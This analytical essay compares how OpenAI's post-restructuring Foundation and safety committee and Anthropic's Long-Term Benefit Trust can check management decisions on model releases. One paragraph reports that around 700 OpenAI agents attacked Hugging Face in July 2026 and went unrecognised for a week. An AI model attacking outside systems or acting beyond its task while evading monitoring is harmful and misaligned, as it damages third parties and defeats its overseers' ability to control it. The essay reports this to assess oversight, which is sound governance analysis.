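The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, which is stricter than a PBC's usual duty to balance different interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

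OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. Before the agreements, OpenAI (2025) had described it as able to delay releases over safety concerns, so its power to halt a release was not entirely new. The agreements made that power harder to remove and gave the attorneys general specific terms to enforce in court.

Other shareholders can also dismiss PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. That is unlikely for now, but a dismissal would become easier if OpenAI issued new shares that reduced the Foundation's percentage.

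Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission but much better than the first plan. The coalition regretted that the mission comes first only in safety and security decisions, and not in others such as lobbying. It also worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth when caution might be safer for the public. It proposed watching five indicators over the following year to judge whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously.

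### The first year

The coalition published a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026), in September, shortly before Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. Together with his appointment, it gives this picture:

| Indicator | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors who sit on both boards keep their two sets of duties apart | OpenAI had published nothing on how they handle conflicts |
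| The nonprofit appoints a new independent director with relevant expertise | Christiano joined |
| The nonprofit appoints an independent and qualified chief executive | No appointment |
| The safety committee gets enough staff and money | No public sign of dedicated staff |
| OpenAI tells the public more | No annual report yet, though the first was not due until the autumn; the document defining the committee's powers remained private |

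Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only Foundation director not also on the PBC's board. The other directors would have had to dismiss themselves or their colleagues to use the Foundation's main power. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that directors in this position would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, so its choice of Christiano is better evidence of commitment to safety than the fact that it appointed someone. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing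 control of AI to an acceptable level. A leader who wanted a compliant committee could have found a more compliant candidate, and Christiano would embarrass the company if he resigned in protest. However, he has no vote on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would only observe the PBC's.

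Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone he designates, still makes the final decision on releases by default. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the most capable models and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or his designee appoints its members and can act without its advice. The board can reverse the decision, so a release normally goes ahead unless the board's safety committee notices a problem and intervenes. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information.

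Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays were expensive or whether they came before or after the recapitalisation. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release against management's wishes.

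It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June the company's responders had linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack, and a week passed before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain says the company may have broken the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident is stronger evidence of poor monitoring than of a violation of that rule, since people can misjudge a danger without thinking about money. If the committee did not hear about the earlier warning signs, its power to intervene was of little use.

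On 18 May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict isn't evidence either way about whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal.

OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. It was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying that OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Waiting could be a real sacrifice, but OpenAI already had a commercial reason to do it. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had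 reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. Prospective shareholders should check whether the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's power over releases would survive a listing.

### The four questions for the old and new structures

A leader who was not committed to safety would have given up very little by accepting the profit caps in 2019. Nonprofit control was riskier for a chief executive, as Altman found when the board dismissed him. Under the new structure, a leader has to accept a committee that can hold back a profitable model, but investors' returns are no longer capped and the Foundation's veto over the business is much narrower than before.

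OpenAI's old structure lasted less than seven years. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might change the details, and to replace the structure it needed the agreement of its own board, Microsoft and the attorneys general. Major changes to the new structure require the Foundation's written consent, and the attorneys general must get 21 days' notice of any that would weaken the Foundation's rights. The notice is probably better protection than the consent requirement, because the Foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's.

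The attorneys general could act under both the old and new structures, but they now have written conditions to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. They are elected officials with many other duties, and they will depend partly on employees to tell them if the company bypasses the committee.

OpenAI's old structure did not hold under pressure. The board could not make Altman's dismissal stick, and OpenAI removed the profit caps before they are known to have reduced any investor's payout. The public evidence on the new structure is Kolter's testimony about two delays of unknown date and length. OpenAI could make that evidence much more useful by publishing each of the committee's interventions, the reason for it, and how long it delayed the model.

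## Judging Anthropic's structure: the Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the stock market listing

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI relied on a nonprofit's board to protect its mission, and Anthropic's founders gave a similar role to a trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors, so the directors have a strong reason to put shareholders first.

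In 2023, Anthropic set out its answer to this problem, "a different kind of stockholder" called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust to make most directors answerable to people who would not profit from the company's success. It did so because the general public can't bargain with a company as customers and suppliers can, even though AI might do the public enormous harm or good.

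### The 2023 design

The Trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The Trust was to elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised certain amounts of money. Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It chose a gradual start, it said, because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting and because young companies often work best with simple governance.

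*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post by Morley, Berger and Simmerman on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, explains the legal details. The three disclosed that they had served as Anthropic's outside counsel and helped draft the arrangement, so their post is a better guide to the designers' intentions than to whether the trust would work. Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

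The designers also included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required would rise as the Trust gained power. The failsafe protects the company if trustees turn out to be foolish or captured by an outside interest, but investors could also use it to overrule trustees who are doing their job. Anthropic did not publish the percentages in 2023, so outsiders could not tell which use was more likely.

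### How the trustees have used their power

The trustees were slow to fill the board seats they controlled. In May 2024 the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was due to gain a second seat that July and a third in November. It appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. By February 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them. In April Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority for the first time.

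That majority lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. His seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Nothing public suggests that management obstructed the appointments, and good candidates without conflicts of interest may be hard to find. But trustees who expected to need their majority soon would have had good reason to fill empty seats quickly.

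The trustees have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, remained from that group. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth place was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment in October and expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure.

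The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his post on the company's prospectus. Trustees like Bernanke have useful experience of making unpopular decisions under great pressure. But none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, so they will need independent advice to judge whether a model is as safe as executives tell them it is.

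### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It has five classes of shares and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as follows:

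| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

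*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept this division of power. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Because the single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, the founders can fill all three seats. Before the listing, common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The founders have therefore gained control of the seat that used to represent investors.

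The founders could not have kept such power through ordinary shares. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Class F also keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new Class A shares the company sells. This control may protect the mission from impatient investors, but outsiders can learn nothing from it about the founders' commitment to safety, because a founder who only wanted to stay in charge would also have asked for it.

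A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven can control all its votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that if they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders in proportion. A serious split among the founders would therefore give ordinary shareholders control of the three seats. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Companies once commonly staggered elections this way to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone.

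One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director, over whom the Trust has less control. If the Trust wants to appoint someone to that seat, or remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, and the exemption allows an executive to help challenge the Trust's choice of director.

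### Counting the votes on a dangerous model

Suppose that Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The Trust has no authority over day-to-day management, so it cannot order the company to wait. It needs a board that will. Suppose also that the three directors elected by the general vote support the release. The result then depends on the Trust's four seats:

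| Situation | Stop | Release | What the Trust can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four Trust directors want to stop | 4 | 3 | It already has the result it wants |
| One ordinary Trust director supports the release | 3 | 4 | Replace that director |
| The designated director supports the release | 3 | 4 | Try to replace that director, but the committee can call an employee vote |
| One Trust seat is vacant and the other three directors want to stop | 3 | 3 | Fill the seat, which may take too long |

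When every seat is full, the Trust can win even if one of its ordinary directors sides with management, as long as it acts before the release. If the designated director sides with management, the employees may decide. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to use employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some issues. Some employees joined because they worry about AI and might well support a delay. But many own shares, and a delay could cost them money. OpenAI's employees also owned shares when they helped reverse Altman's dismissal.

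The case with a vacancy is closest to Anthropic's real position between May and October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published on LessWrong, explained that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. In the example, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie in favour of release. The Trust's formal right to elect a majority would not have helped it until it appointed a fourth director.

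Anthropic adopted a new charter at the listing, and it is unclear whether the chief executive can still break tied board votes. If not, a tied motion would normally fail. A tie would then block a model release if executives need the board's approval first, but allow it if they can go ahead unless the board votes to stop them.

Accounts differ on whether the prospectus says who can pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thought it did, and asked whether that authority would last if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Investors should ask Anthropic which releases need a board vote and what happens if the vote is tied.

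A vacancy among the trustees can also lead to deadlock. One of the five seats was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Four trustees can split two against two, and they might then be unable to agree on a new director when one is needed.

### How independent and durable is the Trust?

Critics have good reason to complain about secrecy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article published in Bilanz, reported in late October that the Trust's terms remained undisclosed. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, so any such power must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement was also private, and loops thought it might restrict whom the Trust could appoint. Anyone assessing the Trust should look for both agreements among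 the exhibits to the prospectus and check what majority of shareholders can change the Trust without its consent.

Another complaint is that the trustees may not be independent. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and they and their successors have chosen everyone since. Frazier called the reliance on a few trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and said the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The doubt is reasonable, but somebody had to choose the first trustees, and investors would hardly have been more neutral. A better test of independence is whether today's trustees would appoint someone Anthropic's executives did not want.

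Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. For example, the founders control three board seats, and if employees vote to keep a designated director whom the Trust wants to remove, that director could give management a fourth vote. This would not work if employees sided with the trustees.

Anthropic's defenders can say that the structure strongly protects the company from the people most likely to demand quick profits. Public investors cannot outvote the founders, so a fund that wanted Anthropic to release models faster could not replace the board by buying more shares. The largest business partners have even less say. Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares with no general vote.

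Anthropic faces financial pressure from its spending commitments as well as from its investors. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Several suppliers are also shareholders, and their contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressed Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic raised about $117 billion in the listing, so it could probably afford to delay one model, but its spending commitments would make a long pause much harder.

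Critics complain that employees and shareholders can check the Trust, but defenders can reply that trustees also make mistakes, and that four or five people who answer to nobody could do great damage to a company they misunderstood. One-year terms, an employee vote on one seat and some way to amend the Trust limit that danger. Stokel-Walker noted that changing the structure also needs substantial agreement among several parties. Some limits are sensible for these reasons, but outsiders need the exact terms to judge whether the limits go too far.

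The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen when guardians of a mission impose large costs on a company. When Unilever bought the business, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the brand moved to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value in the following months. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave its Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors' action backfired, in an analysis reported by Fortune (2026). Anthropic has no parent company that could do the same, so the nearest equivalent would be a large majority of shareholders using the failsafe, and how well the need for that majority protects the trustees will remain untested unless they anger shareholders.

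### Pledges to give away stock and wealth

In October 2026, about a month before the listing, Anthropic announced a plan to put 5% of its stock into a fund that could give to charities or support the company's mission in other ways. KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which the fund's shares would be worth $75 billion. But if Anthropic issues new shares for the fund, every shareholder bears part of the cost, so the plan is weaker evidence about its leaders than a gift of their own money would be. The public should also find out who chooses the recipients, because a company that controls such a fund can use it to improve its own reputation as well as to do good.

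Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all seven Anthropic founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping that pledge would be very expensive for a leader who wanted money above all. At the expected valuation, Amodei's reported 2% stake would be worth about $30 billion, of which he would keep $6 billion. If Anthropic then gained another $100 billion in value, his stake would grow by $2 billion, but he would keep only $400 million of the increase.

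The pledge is therefore some evidence against greed as a motive. It is much weaker evidence against ambition, since a founder who gives away his fortune can still want to win the race to build powerful AI, and may want a higher share price so that he can give more. If the founders haven't signed anything binding, they could also delay or reduce their gifts and risk little more than embarrassment. Neither pledge obliges Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model.

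### The four questions for Anthropic

A leader who wasn't committed to safety would find the Trust harder to accept than PBC status, because it lets outsiders elect most of the board, even if the company chose the first of those outsiders. The founders limited their loss of control by taking 50.1% of general votes and letting employees decide disputes over one seat, but they still gave up the right to appoint most directors.

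Outsiders can't yet tell how easily someone could undo the Trust. Its defenders are probably right that no single group can do so quickly, but the failsafe could still matter a great deal if a few large shareholders and the founders agreed that the trustees were obstructing them.

Enforcement looks weaker than at OpenAI, where two attorneys general can go to court to enforce written conditions. Under the 2023 design, the company and shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough could enforce the Trust, but members of the public could not. If trustees neglected their duties, some of those entitled to complain might benefit from the neglect.

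The Trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management on any important decision. It may have done so in private, or the two may have agreed. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause training, and the trustees are not known to have objected. Amodei himself announced the training delay that November, so neither event showed whether the Trust's directors would overrule him.
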